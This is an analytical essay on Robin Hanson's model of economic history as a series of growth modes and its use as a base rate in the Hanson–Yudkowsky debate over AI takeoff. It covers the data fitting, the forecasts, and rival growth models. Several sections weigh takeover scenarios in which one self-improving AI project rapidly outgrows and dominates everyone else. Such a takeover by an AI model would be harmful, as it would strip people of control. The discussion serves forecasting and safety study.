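# Robin Hanson's economic growth modes as a base rate for AI takeoff

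## How Hanson divides economic history into growth modes

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated, in a long series of blog posts, what would happen once machines could do most of what human minds do. Hanson expected the whole world economy to speed up, as it had after the arrival of farming and then of industry. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. Hanson drew on a model he had worked out ten years earlier, which divides human economic history into a few long periods of steady growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the last. He used it to estimate when another such period might begin and how fast the economy might grow during it.

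Hanson trained as a physicist and worked in aerospace before becoming an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published their exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They were arguing about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to an overwhelming one. "Foom" is a takeoff in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it outgrows everyone else within days or weeks.

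In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson used a distinction from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's work on forecasting. Taking the inside view means reasoning about the causes and details of the case at hand, while taking the outside view means looking at how a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. Hanson thought people rely too much on the inside view because they forget how quickly errors accumulate in a chain of detailed reasoning. His reference class for the arrival of AI was past accelerations in growth, of which he counted perhaps four: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

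Between those occasions, on Hanson's account, the time the economy took to double (its doubling time) stayed about the same, however large the economy had become. An economy that doubles every 15 years, Hanson's figure for the modern world, grows by about 4.7 percent a year. Hanson calls a long period with a roughly constant doubling time a growth mode. The switch from one mode to a faster one is a transition.

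### Two million years in 54 data points

Hanson tracks world product, the total value of everything people produce in a year. Nobody recorded output in the Stone Age, so estimates that go back that far have to start from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence. When a society learned to produce more, its population grew and income per head stayed about the same, so total output rose roughly in step with population. In 1998 the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong used this relationship to turn existing population estimates into a series for world product from one million BC to the present. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised several times through the end of 2000) uses DeLong's series as its main source. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that later worked with the same data, credits Hanson as the first to study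 economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

Hanson did not trust DeLong's figures for the time before 10,000 BC, which came from speculations Edward Deevey published in 1960. He replaced them with two newer estimates, of about ten thousand people around two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 points and measures a year's output by the number of people it could keep alive at subsistence. The two new estimates are the only points for more than 99 percent of the time the series covers. The older one comes from researchers who concluded only that the genetic evidence could not rule out steady exponential growth.

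The recent data also depend on a judgement. DeLong multiplied modern output by four to allow for better products since 1800, which alarmed Hal Finney (2000), a software developer who commented on a draft in a mailing-list message that March. This adjustment accounts for two of the roughly nine doublings that Hanson attributes to industry.

Hanson then looked for the set of steady growth modes that best matched the 54 points. His preferred fit, in the version of May 2000, has three economic modes. He added a row for the growth of animal brains, as a rough guide to what came before people:

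| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Growth during the mode | Power *a* of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 doublings (of brain size) | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 154 times | 8.9 doublings | unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 246 times | 7.6 doublings | 2.4 |
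| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 144 times | more than 9.2 doublings | 0.094 |

Two of the entries, the 6.3-year doubling time and the 2020 date for industry, result from how Hanson joins one mode to the next. They look wrong at first because the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years and industry mattered long before 2020.

### How the formula joins two modes

Hanson first modeled total output as a sum of modes, each growing at its own fixed rate. The sum matched the data well, with an average error of 1.8 percent, but it needed a fourth economic mode with a doubling time of 58 years, between farming and an industrial mode that doubled every 15 years. Hanson could find no natural meaning for this extra mode, which seemed to be needed only because the industrial revolution was slower than a plain sum allows.

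So he replaced the sum with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, combination:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, C is their combined output, and the power *a* sets how sharp the transition is. When *a* equals 1, the formula is ordinary addition. As *a* grows very large, C approaches the larger of x and y, so the economy switches to the new growth rate the moment the new mode's output exceeds the old one's. As *a* shrinks towards zero, the switch takes longer and longer. The three-mode fit has an average error of 1.7 percent and the same number of adjustable parameters as the four-mode sum.

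Economists read a power above 1 as meaning that two activities are substitutes, and a power below 1 as meaning that they are complements, so each makes the other more valuable. Farming's power of 2.4 is consistent with hunting and farming competing for the same land and labour. Industry's power of 0.094 implies that it complemented farming, and Hanson points out that better farming freed workers for factories while industrial technology improved farms.

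The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y. The weight on the new mode is y^a / (x^a + y^a), which starts near zero and climbs towards one. At the fitted crossing date of 2020, x and y are equal, so each has a weight of one half. Farming grows at 1/909, or 0.0011, doublings a year, and industry at 1/6.3, or 0.1587. Their average is 0.0799 doublings a year, or one doubling about every 12.5 years. Hanson (2000), in a reply to Finney, likewise noted that the growth rate midway through a transition is only half its final value, so a doubling time of 15 years over the previous half century was consistent with a mode that would eventually double every 6.3 years.

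The same calculation gives a doubling time of about 96 years in 1750, 27 years in 1900 and 16 years in 1975. Hanson's own figure for 1750 is around a century.

Hanson judges whether a transition is sharp or gradual by comparing its length with the doubling time of the new growth mode. Suppose a transition lasts from when the new mode has a tenth of the weight until it has nine tenths. The switch to farming then took about 2,400 years, which is fewer than three of farming's doubling times. The switch to industry takes a little over four centuries, from the early 1800s to the 2230s, but that is 67 of industry's doubling times, so Hanson calls it gradual.

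Finney read a draft that put the crossing date at 2019, which puzzled him because he doubted that farming still produced more than industry. Hanson's answer is that x and y cannot be the sales of farms and factories, because when two modes are as complementary as these, the formula makes their joint output at the crossing about 1,600 times what either would produce alone. He suggests looking for something that was already growing at the new pace while it was still too small to affect the total. One candidate is science, because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took a century to double. This led him to suggest tentatively that the new mode is the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, whereas the old one spread seeds and tools from neighbour to neighbour.

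A harder problem is that the 6.3-year figure is an extrapolation beyond the data. It depends on growth continuing to speed up within the industrial mode. On the fitted curve, the doubling time falls from about 19 years in 1950 to under 14 in 2003. Yet in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson described growth over that period as relatively steady and saw little sign of recent acceleration in the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures. If the industrial doubling time levels off near 15 years, every forecast that starts from 6.3 years is too fast by a factor of more than two.

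### From past speed-ups to the next doubling time

Hanson's forecast assumes that two quantities stay similar from one transition to the next: the factor by which growth speeds up, and the number of doublings a mode goes through before a faster one replaces it. He treats the past values of each as random draws from a fixed distribution and uses them to estimate what the next value might be.

Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by the size of a past speed-up gives an estimate of the next mode's doubling time. If the next speed-up matches the 246-fold one from hunting to farming, the new doubling time is 1.3 weeks. The 144-fold speed-up from farming to industry gives 2.3 weeks, and the one from brain growth to hunting gives 2.1 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

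The estimate of one to two weeks for the next mode's doubling time is fragile. It rests on three transitions, and in one of them what grew beforehand was the animal brain, which is not an economy. The draft that Finney quoted in March 2000 still used Deevey's population figures, which were fitted with two modes before farming, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. The speed-up between them was only about elevenfold, which would shorten a 6.3-year doubling time to about seven months. The farming and industry figures hardly changed between the two versions, so replacing a few guesses about prehistoric population was enough to turn a range of two weeks to seven months into a range of one to two weeks.

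Dates are even less certain, because there is more than one reasonable way to count doublings. Hanson's table counts how much each mode added to world product. It compares actual output at the end of a mode with what output would have been if only the earlier modes had continued. Farming added 7.6 doublings and hunting added 8.9. Industry passed farming's total in 1976 and hunting's in 1996. Both dates had already passed when Hanson published them, and he took them as a sign that the industrial mode had, by this measure, run longer than farming and hunting. If it lasts as long as brain growth did, about 16 doublings, the next mode arrives in 2072.

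The other way is to count only the doublings a mode goes through after it becomes dominant. For industry, that count starts in 2020, with one doubling every 6.3 years. Farming went through seven and a half such doublings, and the same number for industry would take about 47 years, giving a date of 2067. Using hunting's number gives 2075, and using brain growth's gives 2120. The same history and fitted curve therefore give dates from 1976 to 2120, depending on which past mode serves as the guide and which doublings are counted.

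Hanson counts doublings of the economy rather than years or generations because a new mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can work. In a variant of the idea, a larger economy makes more attempts at finding a new mode. Both versions would tie transitions to the size of the economy, but they don't explain why the amount of growth between transitions should be roughly constant. In 2008 Hanson still attributed any such similarity to "some as yet unknown reason".

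Hanson tested the method by fitting both models to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the following century. World product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The plain sum of modes forecast 35-fold growth, while the CES version, which Hanson prefers, forecast only 22-fold. The CES version put the industrial doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as the later estimate, but placed the crossing in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. The agreement on the doubling time is weaker support than it may seem, since both fits extrapolate to a pace the world has not reached.

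To show what a new transition would be like, Hanson worked through a case with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same gradual power as the industrial revolution. He supposed that the new mode first became noticeable in 2041, when it raised that year's growth rate by 6 percent of its previous level. The effect the year before would have been less than 0.4 percent. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. Even a gradual transition is quick when the new doubling time is this short, since 67 doublings of 2.3 weeks take about three years.

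### How the forecast changed between 1998 and 2008

Hanson has stated the forecast several times, with different numbers. In the earliest version, a mailing-list announcement of June 1998 titled *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he wrote that the economy might move to a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. That range is far wider than the one in the May 2000 paper, and its width seems to come mainly from the plain sum of modes. In the sum that Finney quoted, the current doubling time is 15 years and the past speed-ups run from just under fourfold to about 160-fold. Dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives a range of five weeks to four years. The four-year figure comes from the step between the 58-year mode and the 15-year mode. Hanson could not interpret the 58-year mode and later removed it.

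Hanson also revised the paper's wording during 2000, becoming more cautious about whether the transition would happen but bolder about how fast the new mode would be. In May, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century, to a doubling time "perhaps as short as two weeks". The later text, as quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, replaces "will likely see" with "could see" and gives a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". In the December abstract, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days, rather than weeks as in the May abstract.

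Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum uses rounded figures. The economy doubled every 900 years under farming and doubles every 15 years under industry, and the two past transitions sped growth up by factors of about 250 and 60. Hanson wrote that a similar transition would leave the economy doubling in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so the article's own numbers imply doubling times about three times longer than he stated. The published range does follow from the earlier paper's doubling time of 6.3 years, which gives 1.3 weeks and 5.5 weeks, but that figure does not appear in the article. Combining it with a 60-fold speed-up would also be inconsistent, because the 60 is itself 900 divided by 15.

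In the article, Hanson counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and concluded that a transition was already overdue. Only the comparison with brain growth, at 16 doublings, gave a future date, around 2075. The 2000 paper also gave 2075, but that date came from the hunting era and a different way of counting, so the match is a coincidence. The article's date also assumes that growth keeps accelerating, since six more doublings at a steady 15 years each would last until about 2098.

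In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson made his forecast testable by predicting that, within a century or so, the economy would take no more than five years to shift to doubling every month or faster. A doubling time of three months, the slow end of what the 2008 figures support, would fail that test, even though it would be one-sixtieth of the present doubling time.

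## Could one AI project take over? Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson thought history suggested that an economy doubling every few weeks would have many owners rather than belong to whoever got there first. In his June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that early adopters of a new growth mode gain on everyone else, but that their advantage has shrunk with each transition. He concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, not an AI in a basement taking over the world.

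### Why early adopters gained less each time

Hanson thought this was partly because people have become better at sharing information. When one lineage cannot pass information to another, a useful change spreads only as its carriers displace others. Early humans could not give chimpanzees their better brains, so those brains spread only as humans multiplied. But farming and industry spread partly by imitation, so latecomers shared in the gains.

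Hanson also expected small groups to find it harder to pull ahead as the world became interdependent on a larger scale, because groups that depend on one another have more trouble pushing one another aside. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained considerably more on the rest of the world. What Hanson considered moderate inequality could still be large. In a later post, he allowed that a nation leading in AI might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

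He also pointed to the number of generations in each doubling time. If a leader's head start always lasts the same fraction of a doubling time, it covers fewer generations as doubling times get shorter, and the leader's descendants have less chance to crowd out everyone else. If a generation is 25 years, one doubling took about 9,000 generations under hunting and 36 under farming, and takes less than one under industry. Hanson acknowledged that this argument is sensitive to changes in generation time, which is a serious weakness when it is applied to AI. Software that could copy itself in an hour would go through about 700 generations in a month, far more than the 36 in a farming-era doubling.

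The argument about sharing information also has a weak point. One reader of the post replied that competitors can easily study and copy a farm or factory, but the owner of an AI can keep its code on a private server.

### UberTool and Engelbart

When Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the subject again that November, Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, keep most of the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools do sometimes improve one another in bursts, but he counted no more than three bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

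The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that effective tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

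Yudkowsky was astonished by the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI, but he and Hanson agreed on much of what makes a contest lopsided. Hanson listed factors that widen the gap between competitors, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices and early wins that make later wins easier, and factors that narrow it, such as information leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. He thought recursivity helped explain why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't.

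On 18 November Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10 percent. Hanson expected whole-brain emulation, software that copies the workings of a scanned human brain, to come first. He could not see how the first team to succeed would be much more than a year ahead of its closest rival.

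A one-year lead is short when the economy takes 15 years to double, but in an economy that doubles every month it amounts to twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. Hanson avoids this problem in his argument about generations only by assuming that leads shrink along with the doubling time. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, added that the leading team could make millions of copies of a few loyal people, and that companies and armies often do keep secrets for months or years. Hanson replied that the copies might not stay united, since even twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He said he had never denied that secrets exist, and had claimed only that human projects leak far more to one another than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees.

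### Yudkowsky's graph

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was graphing the wrong thing. He focused on optimization, by which he meant the ability to find a rare good design among a vast number of bad ones. Randomly shuffling a car's parts would almost never produce anything that travels, so whatever produced the car must have been very good at searching. Natural selection and people both search in this sense.

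Yudkowsky argued that for nearly all of history, the process doing the optimizing stayed the same while its products improved. Natural selection produced butterflies and cats, but apart from rare cases such as the evolution of sex, its products did not change how natural selection works. People invented writing and science with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. Output plotted against time can look regular when the process producing it hardly changes. An AI that could rewrite its own code would break this pattern. Yudkowsky wanted to plot results against the optimization power put in, and then work out what happens when the results themselves increase optimization power. He expected a threshold above which an AI would rapidly improve itself, or "foom". Below that threshold, he thought an AI could no more improve itself than a chimpanzee could redesign its own brain.

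Yudkowsky argued in the same way about Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every 18 months. Engineers with human brains produced that trend. He expected progress to speed up if minds running a million times faster took over the work, though he would not say by how much. He called this the weak inside view, which means reasoning from causes but drawing only loose conclusions, on points where the evidence strongly favors one side. He thought it was the best anyone could do with something new, and that the outside view suited cases that closely resemble earlier ones.

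Yudkowsky also argued that it made no sense for Hanson to predict a doubling time of one month regardless of what the next big innovation was. If it were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so, but one month would be far too fast. He thought one month was far too slow for a superintelligence that thinks millions of times faster than people and builds its own molecular factories.

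Yudkowsky looked for precedents from before farming. The first molecule to copy itself had no rivals that could search for better designs, and all life on Earth descends from it. Much later, human brains surpassed those of chimpanzees after only a few million years of separate evolution. In a dialogue he wrote, a sceptic who has seen evolution but never intelligence insists that chimpanzees will do 95 percent as well as humans because they share 95 percent of their genes.

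Hanson accepted both cases as takeovers and attributed them to barriers. Useful genes cannot cross from one species to another, while people can copy one another's ideas. He asked what barrier would stop an innovation from spreading in a world with AI. Yudkowsky answered that a human could not install an improved algorithm for the cortex. This is a good reason to expect people to fall behind, but it does not explain why one AI would leave other AIs behind. Hanson asked about this and wrote that everyone had been waiting for Yudkowsky's argument on that point.

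A day later, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the first nuclear reactor to show how a steady process can change abruptly. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes on average 0.9994 more, the reaction dies away. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team raised the figure to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until they shut it down. Readers pointed out that Fermi could predict from theory when this would happen, whereas Yudkowsky had not yet produced a comparable model of AI. The example shows that such thresholds exist but gives no reason to think AI research will cross one.

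### What should growth rates have shown?

Hanson responded to the drug argument by saying that his forecast was an average over whatever innovation might come next. He had never claimed that every innovation would have the same effect. An average can be right even if it fits neither drugs nor superintelligence, so his reply removes the contradiction. But it also makes the forecast less useful for predicting the effect of AI in particular, because knowing which innovation is coming is a reason to abandon the average.

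Hanson was less confident that the series would continue than his precise doubling times suggest. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it failed to continue, Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not carry on roughly as before. He gave less than 1 percent to a sudden takeover by a single hand-coded AI, so nearly all of that doubt must have been about other outcomes.

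Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the searcher matter most, he reasoned, growth should have jumped most when natural selection and human culture appeared, and much less with cells, sex, writing and science. Yet the last three transitions, to humans, farming and industry, sped up growth by similar factors, while Yudkowsky's theory seemed to require a much larger jump for humans than for the other two. The suggested causes, writing for farming and science for industry, did not fit either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

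Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into what he had written, and that it had not occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. When he did consider farming, he valued it for its consequences, since trade led to records of debt and so to writing, and surplus food supported people who could spend their lives on one subject. This account can accommodate farming, but he worked it out only after Hanson raised the case.

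Yudkowsky's stronger reply was that population and output do not measure optimization. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but uses 10 percent more energy could replace the old kind and still leave fewer wolves, because the supply of rabbits has not changed. Better weapons might likewise reduce the number of people a region can support. Yudkowsky would judge whether evolution had sped up by how quickly new adaptations replace old ones.

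If output is such a poor measure, similar jumps in output can neither refute nor support Yudkowsky's theory. Hanson said he could not see how anyone could be confident in ideas without data to connect them to. Yudkowsky thought that depended on how precise the prediction had to be. Predicting a doubling time requires a close fit to data, but he only wanted to know whether growth would fall within the range that allows a smooth takeoff. He thought that range was narrow, but this was disputed.

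Hanson also asked why changes to the searcher should speed up growth in future when they had not reliably done so in the past. Yudkowsky answered that such changes are rare, so ordinary innovations that lead to others account for most of the record. His claim was about what would happen once an AI could improve itself repeatedly, which nothing had yet done, so historical evidence could do little to settle the disagreement. Hanson agreed that changes to the searcher may well be larger than average, but insisted that many other features of an innovation also matter.

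### Which past cases resemble AI?

The choice of reference class was a problem for Hanson because his forecast depends on grouping AI with farming and industry. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he defended the choice by arguing that which features matter depends on the purpose. A hammer's handle length and head mass matter for how hard it hits, while its texture and colour matter for how it would look on a wall. For predicting the effects of machine minds, he trusted ideas about innovation and economic growth that thousands of researchers had tested over decades.

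Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that using the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming the conclusion. He added that Hanson's examples of reasoning about a hammer all examined the hammer itself, and none inferred anything about it from another object. Grouping AI with farming requires a view about what causes growth, he argued, so Hanson's outside view rests on an inside view. This seems right, and it weakens Hanson's appeal to the research on growth. Economists had tested ideas about how innovations arise and spread, but the series of three or four transitions was Hanson's own.

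Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, used the term "reference class tennis" for disputes over which class of cases to base a forecast on. Hanson compared AI to earlier accelerations in growth. A commenter on the forum Less Wrong compared belief in a coming singularity to other beliefs in the arrival of a new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the change from design by evolution to design by humans. Each choice leads to a different forecast, and after the event each person could say the right class had been obvious.

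The evidence for the outside view comes from cases that are much more alike than Hanson's growth modes. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, but finished about three days before. Students who have handed in several essays a day before the deadline will probably do so again. Yudkowsky compared such predictions to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws, but he did not think farming and AI were similar enough for this kind of prediction.

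In the comments, Hanson objected to the suggestion that he was trying to end the discussion, since he had engaged with Yudkowsky's other arguments at length. He now described inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, and proposed judging ideas by their reliability and track record. That standard is reasonable but does not settle this case, because the track record of concepts from growth economics comes from explaining economies run by people, and "self-improvement" has almost no track record.

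In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) supported the objection with an argument from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to fall when inflation rose. But when the US Federal Reserve tolerated more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the relationship changed. The economist Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that forecasting the effects of a new policy requires a model of the behaviour that produced the old pattern. Yudkowsky thought that growth curves produced by human minds would likewise stop holding once those minds changed.

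Yudkowsky illustrated how much could change with a deliberately naive example. Suppose that researchers who run on computers double the speed of computers in 18 months. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that takes 4.5. The intervals keep halving and add up to 36 months, at which point the speed reaches infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with size. He did not believe the figures, since physical limits would intervene, but he thought the direction was right.

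Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Hanson's picture of an emulation economy, which grows mainly by adding more workers. He expected faster or larger minds to be worth more than extra ones, and better-designed minds to be worth most, because no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. He therefore thought Hanson's growth estimates were too low. In response to a draft, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a formal model does not mean treating it as negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this, but still thought the omission had biased the result in a predictable direction. He also conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust a doubling time of one or two weeks, but it does not yield a better estimate.

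### How far ahead could one insight put a project?

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Hanson (2011) reports in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, so both men lost votes. Hanson gave the win little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

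By then Hanson thought the dispute depended on whether there were undiscovered insights into the general design of minds, each powerful enough to put one team far ahead. He thought computer speed and self-modifying code would not give one team such a lead, because every AI team would have them. Yudkowsky's evidence for such insights included the common factor in human mental abilities, people's many errors in reasoning, and their dominance over chimpanzees. Hanson suggested that abilities might go together because of brain chemistry, and that errors might result from saving time and effort in thinking. Humans might have overtaken chimpanzees by accumulating culture, which brings little benefit until there is enough of it to build on.

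This last explanation accounts for a sudden human advantage without a great leap in brain design, so the chimpanzee comparison is much weaker evidence for foom. Hanson supported his own view by arguing that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements, and that veteran AI researchers saw new designs as rearrangements of old ones. Both points are about research done by people, so Yudkowsky's objection about changing the minds that do the work applies to them too.

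Yudkowsky discussed leaks most fully in 2013. He agreed that knowledge crosses borders, and used this to explain why China was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia by about 3, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. AI would spread similarly if systems were similar enough to exchange improvements and selling an innovation paid better than hiding it. One project could pull away if designs were too different to borrow from, the leaders kept their work secret, and progress accelerated sharply near the end, in which case a lead of seven days might be decisive.

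High enough returns would make the other conditions unnecessary. If a simple trick produced superintelligence within five seconds, rivals would be unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. Yudkowsky said this example was too extreme for even him to find plausible, but it shows that leaks protect lagging projects only if they have time to use what leaks.

Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He still could not see how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could become better at improving software than everyone else combined. The rest of the world would be trying just as hard and would benefit from much the same feedback. A project that kept its improvements secret would also give up the income from selling them. Hanson compared the idea to a medieval blacksmith who forges an "industry" by himself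 and waves it about in the town square. He allowed that emulations might bring a sudden gain, because an emulation that almost works is of little use.

Yudkowsky had already partly answered this in his paper, since a project with high enough returns could get ahead of the rest of the world before anyone had time to copy it. But he had no estimate of the returns, and he ended the paper by proposing them as an open problem.

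## Does the historical record show separate growth modes?

Hanson's forecast uses the sizes of past jumps in the growth rate to predict the next one. This only works if history consisted of separate modes, each with its own steady growth rate. But the historical estimates of population and output also fit two other descriptions. Growth may have sped up continuously as the economy became larger, or it may have stayed slow for thousands of years, with no lasting trend in its rate, and then sped up once, around the industrial revolution.

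### What would make growth speed up?

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer set out the best-known account of continuous acceleration. More people have more ideas, and an idea, unlike a plough, can serve everyone at once. Better techniques then feed more people, who have still more ideas. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, turns this loop into an equation:

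growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is world product, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is mainly depreciation. The exponent B sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate apart from the shocks. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and the curve can reach infinity at a finite date.

Roodman's less technical account for Open Philanthropy explains why B might be above zero. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input grows from two units to six, and output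 rises ninefold, to 36.

On this reading, growth can speed up without a new mode, and it should be speeding up now. Yet income per head in the richest countries has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes this to falling birth rates. From about 1880, people who became richer had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people, and machines and ideas alone could not keep growth accelerating. This reconciles the theory with the past century but changes its forecast. Growth should now accelerate only if something does the work of the missing people, and Davidson suggests that AI could.

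Hanson explains the separate modes by arguing that a new one becomes possible only when the economy is large or advanced enough, but his formula contains no such threshold. Roodman points out that a sum of exponentials implies that every mode was already under way two million years ago and took a long time to become visible. Extrapolated backwards, the 15-year mode in Hanson's plain sum falls below one person's output by the early fifteenth century, so the formula can describe the growth curve but not what caused it.

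Economists have also modeled a single break. In Oded Galor and David Weil's theory, better technology gradually raises the value of education, until parents choose to have fewer children and educate them better. Income per head then rises instead of population. This kind of change happens once and gives no reason to expect another. Garfinkel (2020) concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as Kremer's long acceleration.

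### Fitting the curves

Hanson also fitted a simple hyperbola. Its average error was 10 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for his growth modes, and it reached infinity in 2004.

These percentages make the modes look more accurate than they are. Hanson minimised errors in the logarithm of output, and the percentages seem to be errors in the logarithm too. He used the series in DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), in which world product rose by only 8 percent between AD 1 and 500. An economy doubling every 909 years would have grown by 46 percent. No steady farming mode could stay within 2 percent of DeLong's figures.

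The comparison also favours the modes because they have more adjustable parameters. Each mode needs a starting level and a growth rate, so four modes need eight parameters, while a hyperbola needs at most three. Hanson reported no correction for this, and he judged partly by eye how many modes to include. His plain sum used five modes in the draft that Finney quoted and four in May 2000, after he replaced the prehistoric population figures. In the CES version, two powers set how sharp the transitions are, and each is determined by a single transition.

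AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses DeLong's figures without his allowance for new products and describes growth rates as rising roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. This matches Kremer's interpretation, which is based on nearly the same data.

Forecasting data that a model has not used is a stricter test. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, the plain sum's forecast came close to the following century's 37-fold growth, while the CES version's fell well short. The 37-fold figure includes DeLong's allowance for new products, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. Without it, his figures give 19-fold growth. The allowance rises at a steady rate from 1800, so it also affected the data before 1900 and made the next century easier to extrapolate.

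Roodman built chance into the model. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore all later growth, so an early shock can shift the date of an economic explosion by thousands of years. For each date, the model gives a range of possible outputs based on the previous observation. Roodman chose the parameters that made the actual sequence most likely. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling the economy would raise its growth rate by nearly half if depreciation is small.

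A statistical test on his longer series, which starts in one million BC, rejected steady exponential growth. The result rules out only a single growth rate for all of history, which neither Hanson nor Garfinkel defends.

In his other, more informative test, Roodman refitted the model using only the data before each date, then checked how unusual the next figure was. According to Open Philanthropy, world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to refit the model already included the earlier surge. All four figures since 1990 were unexpectedly low. Growth rose above the long-run trend in the nineteenth century and later fell below it, so the industrial revolution looks more like a break than part of a smooth acceleration.

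The forecast date of the explosion has also moved. Roodman's preferred model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. When he stopped the data at 2000, the date was 2031, so nineteen more years of data made it sixteen years later. He does not expect output to become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and might either grow enormously or collapse. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. But the growth rate of world population peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Open Philanthropy notes.

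### Growth since 2000

Hanson's CES curve puts the world halfway into the industrial mode in 2020, when the economy should have been growing by about 5.7 percent a year. Open Philanthropy reports that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, to $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, which is an average growth rate of 3.7 percent a year.

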